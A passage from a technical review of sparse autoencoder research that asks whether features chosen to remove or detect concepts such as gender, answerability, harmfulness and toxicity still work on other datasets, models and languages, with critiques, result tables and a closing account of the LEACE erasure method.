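Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were the exception. They generally improved with size on Gemma-2-2B, but their advantage didn't appear on Pythia-160M. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a different way to train SAEs, also reports results that differ between the two models. Its SAEs beat standard ones at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B only when more than about 110 features were active per token. An SAE design that separates two concepts well in one language model may have no such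 advantage in another.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which Karvonen and colleagues introduced alongside SCR, needs only a dataset with several classes, whereas SCR needs one with two labels that a researcher can make coincide. For each class, they train a probe to distinguish that class from all the others, and choose the features that contribute most to the probe. They then ablate one class's features at a time and measure the accuracy of every probe. The score is high if the ablation lowers the accuracy of that class's probe but not the accuracy of the others.

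Suppose that ablating the nurse features lowers the accuracy of the nurse probe by 25 points and that of the probes for other professions by 2 points on average. The difference of 23 points is the nurse features' contribution to the score. If the other probes had fallen by 20 points, the difference would be only 5, and the features would evidently carry something the professions share, such as medical vocabulary or the style of a biography.

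TPP is a useful check on side effects, but it is hard to interpret alone. Karvonen and colleagues found that it gives higher scores to SAEs with more than 400 active features per token, well above the usual range, while SCR doesn't. When they trained SAEs on a language model with random weights, most of their benchmark scores were much lower than for the trained model, but TPP scores were not. They warn against comparing TPP scores between the two models, because probes on the random model start from much lower accuracy.

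### Amazon reviews

All the SHIFT results above come from biographies. Karvonen and colleagues also ran SCR on Amazon reviews, using product category in place of profession and sentiment in place of gender. For example, a biased set could contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs. They used three pairs of categories: books versus CDs and vinyl, software versus electronics, and pet supplies versus office products.

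They tested only Gemma-2-2B, because probes on Pythia-70M were poor at identifying the product category. They report that their main findings also held on the reviews, where SAEs could remove the unwanted signal and the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs did better than the basic one.

This is encouraging for the method, since sentiment is a very different kind of concept from gender. Reviewers can express dislike of a product in many ways that use no negative words. But Karvonen and colleagues chose new features for each pair of categories, including their second pair of professions, architects and journalists. The results therefore show that re-selecting features works, not that a frozen set of features transfers.

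The benchmark also selects among the datasets, using only pairs for which the biased probe reached at least 60% accuracy on both concepts, because there is nothing to repair if the probe ignores one of them. That makes sense for a benchmark, but the scores therefore come from cases where both concepts were easy for the probe to use.

### When the concept removed was profession

The Pythia and Gemma results in the 2024 paper mostly measure the removal of different concepts, even though they look like the same test on two models. The biased Pythia-70M probe relied on gender slightly more than profession for professors and nurses, and much more for architects and journalists. Karvonen and colleagues removed gender from it to improve profession accuracy. Their Gemma-2-2B probe had mostly learned profession, so they removed profession to improve how well its predictions matched gender.

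| Model and professions | Before: profession | Before: gender | After: profession | After: gender | Concept removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor / nurse | 72% | 77% | 91% | 52% | Gender |
| Pythia-70M, architect / journalist | 63% | 86% | 88% | 53% | Gender |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor / nurse | 86% | 64% | 65% | 83% | Profession |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect / journalist | 80% | 69% | 55% | 94% | Profession |

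The figures after ablation are the best from any SAE tested, not typical results. Even so, the best ablation on Gemma's professors and nurses left a 65% match with profession, while the match with gender on the Pythia probes fell almost to chance. Profession might be harder to remove because biographies express it in so many ways. But the models and SAEs also differ, and the remaining match on architects and journalists was only 55%.

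The Gemma half of this table is therefore irrelevant to whether gender ablation works on more than one model. Averaging SCR scores over the two models would mix gender removal with profession removal.

Karvonen and colleagues say that the direction of the bias depends on the language model. It can't depend on the model alone, because Marks and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B probe was strongly biased towards gender.

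| Biased professor / nurse probe | Profession | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Pythia-70M, Karvonen and colleagues | 72% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Yin and colleagues | 69.6% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues | 86% | 64% |

Every row adds up to between 149 and 150, so each probe was almost always right when gender and profession agreed. The probes differ in which one they followed when the two disagreed. Gender and profession predict the label equally well in the biased training set, so details of the training determine which one a probe follows.

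Marks and colleagues made one pass over the data with a learning rate of 0.01. Karvonen and colleagues made five passes over 4,000 texts, cut to 128 tokens each, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 16.

The choice of layer may also matter. Marks and colleagues found that many Gemma layers did equally well on the biased data, so they used the balanced set to pick layer 22, where the biased probe generalised worst. They say they wanted a test with the most room for improvement, and they made no other choice this way. Their 67.7% is therefore a deliberately bad starting point and doesn't show how biased a Gemma probe would usually be.

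*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of how classifiers handle misleading shortcuts in text, also uses Bias in Bios. It flips a quarter of the training labels to induce a gender bias, because the vocabulary of each profession otherwise predicts the label so well that the classifier doesn't learn to rely on gender.

These choices directly affect the SCR score. If a probe starts at 67.7% accuracy and the ceiling is 95%, each percentage point gained or lost changes the score by about 0.04. If the probe starts at 86%, each point changes it by about 0.11. The same features can therefore get very different scores on the same biographies, and scores from different papers are comparable only if the starting accuracies are similar.

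### How much of this is just pronouns?

Marks and colleagues note that many of the features they found for the Pythia-70M probe just detect gendered pronouns or names. SHIFT may therefore have been doing something much simpler than removing a concept.

Critics later tested this by splitting the 55 ablated features into two groups. Ten of them belong to the SAE at the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up each token and hasn't yet combined it with its neighbours. A feature there can register that a token is "she", but it can't use the rest of the sentence. The other 45 belong to later parts of the model. These are the results with the original probe, before any retraining:

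| Features ablated in Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 at the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

Ablating the 10 embedding features worked nearly as well as ablating all 55, and better than ablating the other 45 together, especially for the worst group. Karvonen and colleagues reported similar results in their appendix, where ablating features everywhere gave 88%, ablating only at the embedding layer gave 86%, and ablating everywhere except the embedding layer gave 84%.

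Ablating the later features alone raised worst-group accuracy from 24.4% to 58.5%, so they are clearly of some use. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, a single TopK SAE at layer 4 reached 90% without any embedding features. But a feature in a later layer can also be a pronoun feature, because the model carries information about each word forward through its layers. These results therefore don't show that the later features detect gender from anything except pronouns and names.

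The critics then dropped the SAEs, deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies, and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text. At layer 1 of Pythia-70M, this probe reached 93.7% accuracy on balanced data and 89.2% in its worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with a new probe.

The two results come from different layers, however. At layer 4, where SHIFT's probe was, the word-deletion probe reached only 86.5%. This may be because the model's activations by layer 4 encode gender inferred from clues still in the text, such as first names, but the results aren't enough to confirm this. SHIFT therefore did better at the layer where both were tried, but someone who only wants a good profession classifier can use layer 1.

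In another model, the critics trained probes on only the token embeddings, averaged over each biography. After word deletion, a probe trained on biased data reached 92.7%, compared with 89% for one trained on the original balanced texts. So a probe can do this task with little help from a language model and without features for abstract concepts.

Deleting the pronouns from the biographies removes the words that determined each person's gender label in the dataset. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a "hard-text" version of the biographies that keeps these pronouns.

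### Samuel Marks's reply

Samuel Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, accepted the main criticism that word deletion does as well as his method on Bias in Bios. He treated this as separate from whether SHIFT does what it is supposed to do. The ablation might have removed so little that a new probe could learn the gender shortcut again, but this didn't happen.

He also pointed out that a researcher can only delete gendered words after realising that gender is the problem, whereas looking through a classifier's features can expose a correlation nobody had noticed. This is a real advantage of the original method, but Bias in Bios demonstrates it only weakly because the researchers had built the gender bias into the training data themselves. The automated version, SCR, loses this advantage.

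Marks was less confident in the obvious defence that SHIFT should still work where deleting words doesn't. He argued that if SHIFT succeeded here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it might fail in the same cases. He thought the results without embedding features were very weak evidence that SHIFT works more generally, and that only tests on other tasks could settle this. He suggested that the Amazon reviews might be suitable.

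Amazon reviews look like a better test because a researcher can list almost all the English pronouns in a minute, but no such list exists for the ways a reviewer can express disappointment. An SAE would show an advantage over word deletion if it removed sentiment where deleting "bad", "terrible" and similar words failed. The SCR results on Amazon reviews don't include that comparison, so they leave Marks's question open.

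### What this predicts for other gender cues

If the 55 features are mostly pronoun and name features, a frozen list should do well on some new datasets and badly on others, depending on how people write.

The ablation should work well on biographies of, say, surgeons and dietitians from the same source. "She" is the same token whatever the person's job, so the same features will be active and zeroing them will remove the strongest cue. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the features represent gender in general, because deleting a list of gendered words would transfer just as well.

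The list should do much worse on texts that seldom use gendered pronouns. Job applicants write "I", and some staff pages use "they" or repeat the surname. The 10 embedding features would mostly be inactive there, so ablating them would have little effect. A probe trained on biased examples could still use words such as "husband", or mentions of a women's college or membership in a women's professional society. De-Arteaga and colleagues' test on stripped biographies showed that such cues exist, although they are much weaker than pronouns. There would probably be less bias to repair, too.

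The later features are harder to predict. The one that is active on female-related words and promotes "husband" and "née" might well respond to family words in a text without pronouns, or it might depend on a nearby "she". A direct test would be to delete the pronouns and titles from the biographies, train a biased probe at layer 4, and ablate the same 55 features. If the features capture more than those words, the probe's output should match gender less often than with word deletion alone.

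## Whether chosen features still detect their concept on other datasets

A frozen list of gender features can remove gender from a new dataset only if some of the features still respond to gender there. Researchers can check this without ablation by comparing the features' activations with labels. They have done so for several other concepts, usually by choosing features on one dataset, fitting a small classifier to those features' activations, and applying both unchanged to other datasets.

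Many of the results are AUROC scores, which give the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold used to separate the two classes.

### Recognising unanswerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that show whether a question has an answer. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 and two of Google's public SAEs for it, at layers 20 and 31, with about 131,000 features each. They chose features on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions about them. The passages answer only half of these questions. They then tested the features on four other datasets.

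| Target dataset | Examples | What makes a question unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| IDK | 484 | The passage lacks the answer, as in SQuAD |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question comes with the passage of a similar question |
| Equations | 2,000 | The last equation contains a variable with no given value |
| Celebrities | 600 | The question asks the age of an invented person instead of a famous actor |

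For each feature, they took its value on the last token of the prompt and fitted a slope and an intercept to predict the label. They ranked the features by how well they predicted the label on SQuAD, then applied the best ones to the other datasets with the same slopes and intercepts. The baseline was a linear probe on the whole activation, trained on the same SQuAD examples.

On SQuAD itself, the best features at layer 31 reached an accuracy of about 0.8, and the probe reached about 0.9. The probe's higher accuracy is unsurprising, since it has many more weights to fit to the data.

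Neither the SQuAD features nor the probe was reliable on the other datasets. Several of the features did well on the equations, as did the probe. A few features matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did poorly. The features did badly on BoolQ. Results were generally worse at layer 20, where only one of the top features beat chance on the celebrity questions.

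The SAEs did contain better features for these datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues repeated the search on each dataset separately, they always found a single feature with an accuracy above 80%. But the good layer-20 features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities weren't the ones found on SQuAD. Testing only re-selected features would therefore have hidden the fact that the SQuAD features worked unchanged on only some of the datasets.

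One possible reason is that "answerable" covers several different things. A SQuAD question is answerable if the passage contains the answer, while a question about Gerard Butler's age is answerable if the model learned facts about him in training. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that separate features represent knowledge about celebrities. A search on SQuAD would not select for those features.

The frozen slopes and intercepts may also explain some of the failures. In a hypothetical example, a feature averages 4 on answerable SQuAD questions and 2 on unanswerable ones, so the classifier's threshold is 3. If the same feature is always 8 on answerable equations and 6 on unanswerable ones, it separates the two kinds perfectly, but the classifier labels them all answerable and gets 50% accuracy. Refitting only the slope and intercept on the new data would show whether the feature had stopped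 tracking the concept or its values had only shifted. Only the first would be a problem for ablation, because zeroing a feature doesn't involve a threshold.

Heindrich and colleagues built groups of up to five features by repeatedly extending the 50 best groups with each of the 500 best single features. Larger groups did better on SQuAD, but on the other datasets they did no better than the best single feature, and sometimes worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the groups, because a researcher would need labels from the new dataset to know which single feature was best. Still, adding features selected on SQuAD seems mostly to have added information specific to SQuAD.

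When they chose features on 2,000 BoolQ examples instead, transfer was considerably worse in most cases. They point out that BoolQ contains only one kind of unanswerable question, which its creators produced by mixing up similar examples. Rewording the instructions around the SQuAD passages in five different ways made little difference to either the features or the probe.

The linear probes were also inconsistent. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten on different samples of SQuAD, and although the probes pointed in similar directions, their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. An SAE feature's direction is fixed, so it does not vary with the sample, but the sample still affects which feature the search picks.

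Most of their main results use the encoder's output before the activation function, which has a value even when the feature counts as inactive. This finds more features that predict the label, but some of them might be inactive on most of the texts, and so useless for removing the concept by ablation. They repeated the analysis with ordinary activations and found fewer relevant features, some of which still generalised well.

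### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, using activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The task turned out to be very easy for linear probes, which makes the weakness of the SAE features easier to see. They had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind. Another 3,850 examples came from new datasets and included prompt modifications held out of training.

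They expected SAE features to do best on the shifted examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn spurious patterns in the training data than one that can use the whole activation.

The ordinary linear probe instead transferred better than the sparse SAE probes. Its AUROC was 1.0 on the validation set and 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. With more features, the sparse probes became almost perfect on data like the training set. Five features closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training examples. But these probes were distinctly worse on the shifted data. It made little difference whether the team chose the features by mean difference or with a sparse regression.

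One possible cause of the gap between the SAE features and the linear probe was that Google had trained the SAEs on general text instead of conversations. Finetuning them on chat data closed only about half of the gap overall, though in some cases the best single feature then came close to the probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation, which combines all the features. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than a probe trained on the original activation.

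| SAE | Loss in AUROC, same kind of data | Loss in AUROC, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the reconstruction seems to preserve everything the probe needs, although scores this close to 1 leave little room for a difference to show. On the shifted data, the probe loses 0.048 and scores about 0.95. Finetuning recovered less than a fifth of that loss, so it improved the sparse probes much more than the reconstruction as a whole.

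The SAE also helped the linear probe. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best SAE features for detecting harmful prompts tracked question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers then removed such formatting differences from the data. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too and transferred less well.

They offer four possible explanations for the result and think the answer is a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't help a sparse probe. Or it may be such a combination, but the SAE mixes the basic concepts up with others. The SAE may also lack some of the necessary directions. Finally, it may represent misleading patterns in the training data just as neatly as the real signal, so making the probe sparse doesn't favor the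 real signal.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, provide some support for the idea that SAEs learn poor directions. They tested SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, in combinations absent from training. The SAEs did badly even when they replaced the encoder with a slower method that works out the active features from scratch for each input. Given the true directions, the slower method recovered the concepts almost perfectly. But they also argue that linear probes should fail on new combinations, and the linear probe for harmful intent didn't fail.

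### Would vetted features do better?

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks objected that a sparse probe isn't a fair test of what SAEs are for. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The experiment tests whether relying on few concepts makes a classifier more robust, and he thought there had never been a strong reason to expect that. In his view, the fair test is to have a person use their understanding of the features to approve or reject them, as in SHIFT.

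A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The team had turned away from SAE research partly because of this experiment, but also because other attempts to use SAEs had failed and the successes seemed to them narrow or contrived.

Marks is right that a mechanical search for predictive features differs from SHIFT. If the training set makes questions look harmless, a sparse probe may well pick the question mark feature, while a person using SHIFT would reject it. However, his objection doesn't apply to the probes on the reconstruction. Those could use every feature, so their worse performance on the shifted data suggests a problem with the SAE itself, and human review can't make up for features that the SAE never learned.

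In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried something close to the test Marks wanted, using language models to vet the features. For three tasks that had transferred badly, they took the eight features with the largest mean differences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The researchers also told o1 how the test data would differ, which someone preparing for an unknown dataset couldn't do.

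Keeping only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the probe needed all eight features, but they also say the AUROC increased by 0.077 after pruning, which would imply the reverse. Pruning thus helped a little in at least two cases, but it recovered only a small part of the performance the probes had lost on the new data.

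### A living room in French

These three tasks came from a larger experiment on eight datasets, with Gemma-2-9B and an SAE of about 131,000 features at layer 20. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on ordinary examples and tested each on 300 examples that differed from the training data. For three tasks, they changed the language of the text. For another three, about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. For the last two, on grammar and logical entailment, they used existing test sets of unusually hard examples. They compared the SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the activation because their usual "quiver of arrows" method picks a probe by its validation score, which doesn't show which probe will do best when the test data differ.

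Logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes on the altered data, but it also did better on ordinary data. Under normal conditions, on a random subset of the 113 datasets, SAE probes did better only 2.2% of the time. Their weaker results after a shift are therefore partly due to a weakness they already had.

One of their tasks is to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and the altered test set is in French. The top-ranked feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", reached an AUROC of 0.99 by itself in English but only 0.64 in French. The researchers then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

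Neither the English score nor the description would have revealed this failure. A person vetting the feature would have correctly judged it relevant to the task and approved it. A SHIFT feature accurately described as "female pronouns" could fail in the same way on a French biography that uses "elle".

One of the eight tasks was to distinguish male historical figures from others. The best single feature for this task in ordinary conditions was one that a language model described as responding to references to women. The task wasn't among the three that the researchers singled out for poor transfer. That is mildly encouraging for gender features, but a short prompt about a historical figure is very different from a biography full of pronouns.

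### Toxic comments in five languages

Changing the language does less damage in some other cases. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers to detect toxic text in one language and applied them to others. They used SAEs for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. They summed each feature's activation over a text, recorded a 1 if the total exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to all of these values. Each SAE had 16,000 or 131,000 features, so this method is very different from choosing a handful of features.

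The table compares a classifier trained on English with one trained on the target language, both for the base model. The last column gives the overlap between the 20 most important features for each language, calculated as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists.

| Test language | F1, trained on English | F1, trained on the test language | Overlap of top 20 features |
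|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

An overlap of 0.237 means that English and Russian shared about eight of their top 20 features, while English and Chinese shared about two. Languages with more overlap also had better transfer, and the order was the same in the instruction-tuned model. This could be chance with only four languages, but we would expect it if some toxicity features respond to meaning in several languages and others respond to particular English words.

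Language is probably not the only cause of the losses. If it were, translating the texts into English should have helped a lot, but when Gallifant and colleagues tried this, the scores barely changed. German went from 0.710 to 0.708 and Chinese from 0.592 to 0.593. Perhaps the people who labelled the German and Chinese texts had a different idea of toxicity, or the texts contain different kinds of abuse. Translation may also soften insults.

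The claim that SAE features do better than raw activations doesn't really hold for transfer. In the cross-language experiments with the base model, the average F1 at layer 20 was 0.794 with all SAE features and 0.792 with a probe on the activation, and at layer 31 it was 0.766 and 0.765. The SAE classifier also had an advantage, since it used every token of the text while the probe used only the last.

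The ten features with the largest mean differences did surprisingly well, scoring 0.76 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 31, where they beat the full set. Using 20 or 50 features gave the same scores to two decimal places. The ten-feature result is the most relevant to concept ablation, because a researcher could inspect and zero that many features. However, the experiments provide little evidence about other kinds of change, and Gallifant and colleagues suggest testing whether features still work when the texts come from social media instead of news, or are informal instead of formal.

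### Photographs, sketches and paintings

Image models are convenient for testing this because several datasets show the same kinds of objects as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in very different forms. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ImageNet, then trained classifiers to recognise the objects from all of the SAE's features. For comparison, they also trained classifiers directly on the image model's output. They tested both kinds of classifier on new photographs (V2), pencil sketches, unusually difficult photographs (A) and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons (R). Each cell gives the accuracy in percent without the SAE, then with it.

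| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| V2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| A | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| R | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The SAE raised accuracy in only five of the twelve tests on shifted data, though Olson and colleagues describe this as SAEs improving generalisation. Most of the gains are small, and the largest change in the table is DINOv2's loss of almost nine points on artistic renditions. Olson and colleagues say they couldn't tune the classifiers extensively, and more tuning might have improved the baselines. They also suggest that ResNet does badly because, unlike the other two models, it was trained only on ImageNet, so its representations are less general to begin with.

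Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained an SAE for CLIP on ImageNet alone and checked which images in other datasets activated each feature most strongly. If a dataset contained the feature's concept, these images tended to show it. If not, the feature's activation was low or the images had nothing obvious in common. In one example, the same feature was active on the part of the picture showing a hen in two pictures with different styles.

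This is closer to what an ablation needs, because it concerns single features with a recognisable meaning. But the evidence comes mostly from looking at example images. These show that a feature activates most strongly on the right concept, but they don't measure how many images of hens, for example, a hen feature misses.

### Which features transfer

Features seem to transfer when the new data contain the evidence they responded to in the old data. The features kept working when the instructions around a SQuAD passage were reworded but the passage and question stayed the same. The DINOv2 features transferred well to new photographs of the same objects but poorly to paintings and cartoons. The English "living room" feature had nothing to respond to in French.

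How similar two datasets look is a poor guide to whether features chosen on one will still detect their concept on the other. BoolQ resembles SQuAD much more than a list of equations does, yet the SQuAD features did better on the equations than on BoolQ. That would have been hard to predict from the SQuAD results, and Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the field needs a way to predict which features will generalise.

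Probes that don't use SAEs have the same problem. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations (statements that a text generator has made up) on the RAGTruth dataset and tested them on HaluEval. The AUROC was between 0.837 and 0.943 for question answering but only between 0.643 and 0.704 for summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries labeled for hallucinations.

Transfer can occur between datasets that don't share their best features, although the toxicity results suggest otherwise. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) shows this with individual neurons of Gemma 3 4B instead of SAE features. Separate searches on three question-answering datasets found sparse sets of neurons that predict hallucinations. The sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neurons in common, but the classifiers from each of the three datasets performed above chance on the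 other two.

A likely explanation is that many neurons carry similar information and a sparse search keeps only some of them, so small differences in the data can produce a completely different list. Either list works for detection, but zeroing the neurons on one list may leave those on the other intact for a new classifier to use.

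## Whether removing a concept carries over to other datasets and tasks

To test frozen ablation directly, researchers would choose gender features on one dataset, switch off the same features on another, and check whether a classifier or model still relies on gender there. Most ablation studies choose and test features on the same dataset. Gadgil and colleagues used biographies from Bias in Bios for both steps, and Bărbălau and colleagues used half of each image dataset as reference data for experiments on that same dataset.

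Shan and Mueller (2025) come closest to directly testing whether removing a concept carries over. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, they looked for bias features with simple prompts, then ablated gender features on an established set of pronoun puzzles. Most of the other evidence comes from methods that project directions out of a model's activations instead of zeroing SAE features.

### From word lists to pronoun puzzles

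Shan and Mueller gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B lists of eight first names or professions and asked it to label each with a gender, race or level of education. They wanted to reduce stereotypes, such as labelling every nurse "Female", without damaging the model's recognition of names, since knowing that a name usually belongs to a woman is legitimate knowledge.

They ranked features by attribution, using integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the probability of the model's answer, and by correlation, measuring how closely each feature's activation tracks the demographic label. They took the top 100 features per layer from each ranking, then tested each list, the features on both lists, and the attribution features not on the correlation list. They ablated features at every other layer, so ablating a full list removed roughly 2,000 features, compared with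 the 43 or 55 that SHIFT removed.

The pronoun puzzles come from Winogender, a benchmark of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. An invented example is "The electrician told the customer that she had left her tools in the van." In 240 of the sentences, the pronoun conflicts with the gender of most people in the occupation, so a model that relies on stereotypes will tend to get them wrong. Shan and Mueller ablated the gender features for professions and measured accuracy. The last column below is calculated from their other figures, assuming Winogender has equal numbers of male, female and neutral pronouns.

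| Features ablated | All sentences | Pronoun conflicts with stereotype | Pronoun fits stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 69.6% | 87.0% |
| Attribution | 81.4% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| Correlation | 81.3% | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| On both lists | 81.1% | 78.3% | 85.1% |
| Attribution only | 81.2% | 78.9% | 85.0% |

With the attribution features turned off, the gap between the last two columns shrank from about 17 points to about 5. Shan and Mueller describe this as evidence about the features from their earlier prompts, which implies that they didn't choose new ones, but they don't say so outright. If they did reuse the same features, this is a clear success on a task very different from labelling a list of words.

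A bigger problem is that ablating any of the four sets of features worked about equally well. The correlation list and the "attribution only" list have no features in common, yet ablating either one gave almost the same accuracy. On the profession prompts, ablating the "attribution only" features had reduced gender bias slightly, while ablating the correlation features hadn't reduced it at all. Perhaps both lists contain enough redundant gender features to produce this result. But zeroing any large set of active features might also weaken the model's stereotypes, and the results include no ablation of random features to rule this out. SHIFT included this control, and ablating random features had no effect there.

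### From names to professions

Shan and Mueller also tested frozen transfer between their own tasks. They chose features on the name prompts, for example, and ablated them on the profession prompts.

To measure bias, they presented each of 41 professions eight times and calculated the KL divergence between the model's answers and an even split across the labels. The changes they report for individual professions fit logarithms to base 2. On that scale, 0 means an even split, and a model that always gives a profession the same label scores 1 for gender and 2 for race. These are the averages across professions for the attribution features:

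| Where they chose the features | Gender bias in professions | Race bias in professions |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.686 | 0.910 |
| Names, with gender or race labels | 0.644 | 0.599 |
| Professions, with gender or race labels | 0.662 | 0.700 |
| Professions, with education labels | 0.619 | 0.821 |

Removing features chosen on names reduced the bias in professions more than removing features chosen on professions did, which looks like excellent transfer. Recognition changed little, with accuracy on the gender of names rising from 87.3% to 88.0% and accuracy on race falling from 94.9% to 92.9%.

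The effect on gender stereotypes is much weaker than it looks, however, and may amount to three changed answers out of about 330. Shan and Mueller list reductions of 0.59 for cook and 0.54 each for CEO and supervisor, and say that almost none of the other professions changed. If the model goes from giving a profession the same label eight times out of eight to seven times out of eight, the divergence drops by 0.54. A drop of 0.59 is what one change among seven valid answers would produce. Averaged over all 41 professions, these three reductions come to 0.041, which is nearly all of the overall reduction of 0.042.

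Ablating the education features reduced gender bias by about 10%, more than ablating either set of features chosen with gender labels. This also casts some doubt on the idea that the ablation removes gender.

The effect on race was larger but uneven. Bias fell by more than 1 for engineers and sheriffs and rose by about 0.3 for janitors and carpenters. Across the ablations, only 73.6% of the model's labels in the race and profession category were valid, and Shan and Mueller left the invalid ones out of the bias calculation.

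Features that tracked race well were often bad ones to ablate, and even a list that detected race perfectly on a new dataset could make the model more biased when ablated there. Ablating the correlation features chosen on names raised race bias in professions from 0.910 to 1.125, and ablating the features on both lists raised it to 1.784, close to the maximum. Ablating the correlation features chosen on professions also raised the bias and cut recognition of race from names to 81.1%.

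For education, the pattern was the reverse. The reference was the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' distribution of education in each profession. Ablating correlation features reduced the divergence from 1.692 to 1.172, while ablating attribution features raised it to 2.969, because the model started to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. Before the ablation, it gave counselors a master's degree 75% of the time, and afterwards it gave them a bachelor's degree 86% of the time. Ablating the attribution features for gender in professions, which had slightly reduced gender bias, also raised the education divergence, to 2.266.

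### What the ablated features were

Few people would recognise the top attribution features as gender or race features. Shan and Mueller describe five, which respond to numbers and dates, programming syntax, and technical terms. They suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups.

A simpler possibility is that features for code and numbers may help the model produce the strict format the prompts require, with one word, a hyphen and a label on each line. Ablating the attribution features for gender in professions made the model's output much less predictable to another language model, raising its perplexity by 70.5%, which suggests that the ablation disrupted more than a stereotype.

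The results also depend heavily on the prompt's layout. In the second format, the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it. For race, every ablation now increased the bias and made the model worse at recognising names. For gender, the attribution and correlation ablations still reduced bias, but recognition got worse. Shan and Mueller appear to have chosen features separately for each format, so even re-selecting features didn't reproduce the result for race.

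The formats also differ in where the ablation acts. In the first, it acts on the name or profession just before the model labels it, while in the second it acts on the label the model has already written. This difference may partly explain the reversal for race.

### A guarantee that holds on one dataset

Ablating a list of SAE features does not guarantee that the concept is gone, even on the source dataset. Some projection methods do give that guarantee, which makes them useful for working out what can go wrong on new data.

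The best-known method is LEACE ("least-squares concept erasure"), from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). They proved that no linear classifier can detect a concept if and only if the mean activation is the same in every class. Equal means are enough because, for the usual convex losses, replacing each text's activation with the mean of its class can't increase a linear classifier's average loss. If every class has the same mean, the classifier then gives every text the same score, so its original average loss was no lower than that of a constant guess.

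A nonlinear classifier can still predict a concept when the group means are equal. In the earlier example of a feature that is 1 for every man and either 0 or 2 for women, a classifier that checks whether the value is 1 identifies everyone's gender.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $W$ rescales the activations so they vary equally in all directions. $P$ projects onto the direction (or directions, if there are more than two classes) in which the rescaled activations covary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula therefore subtracts the part of $x$ that predicts the concept.

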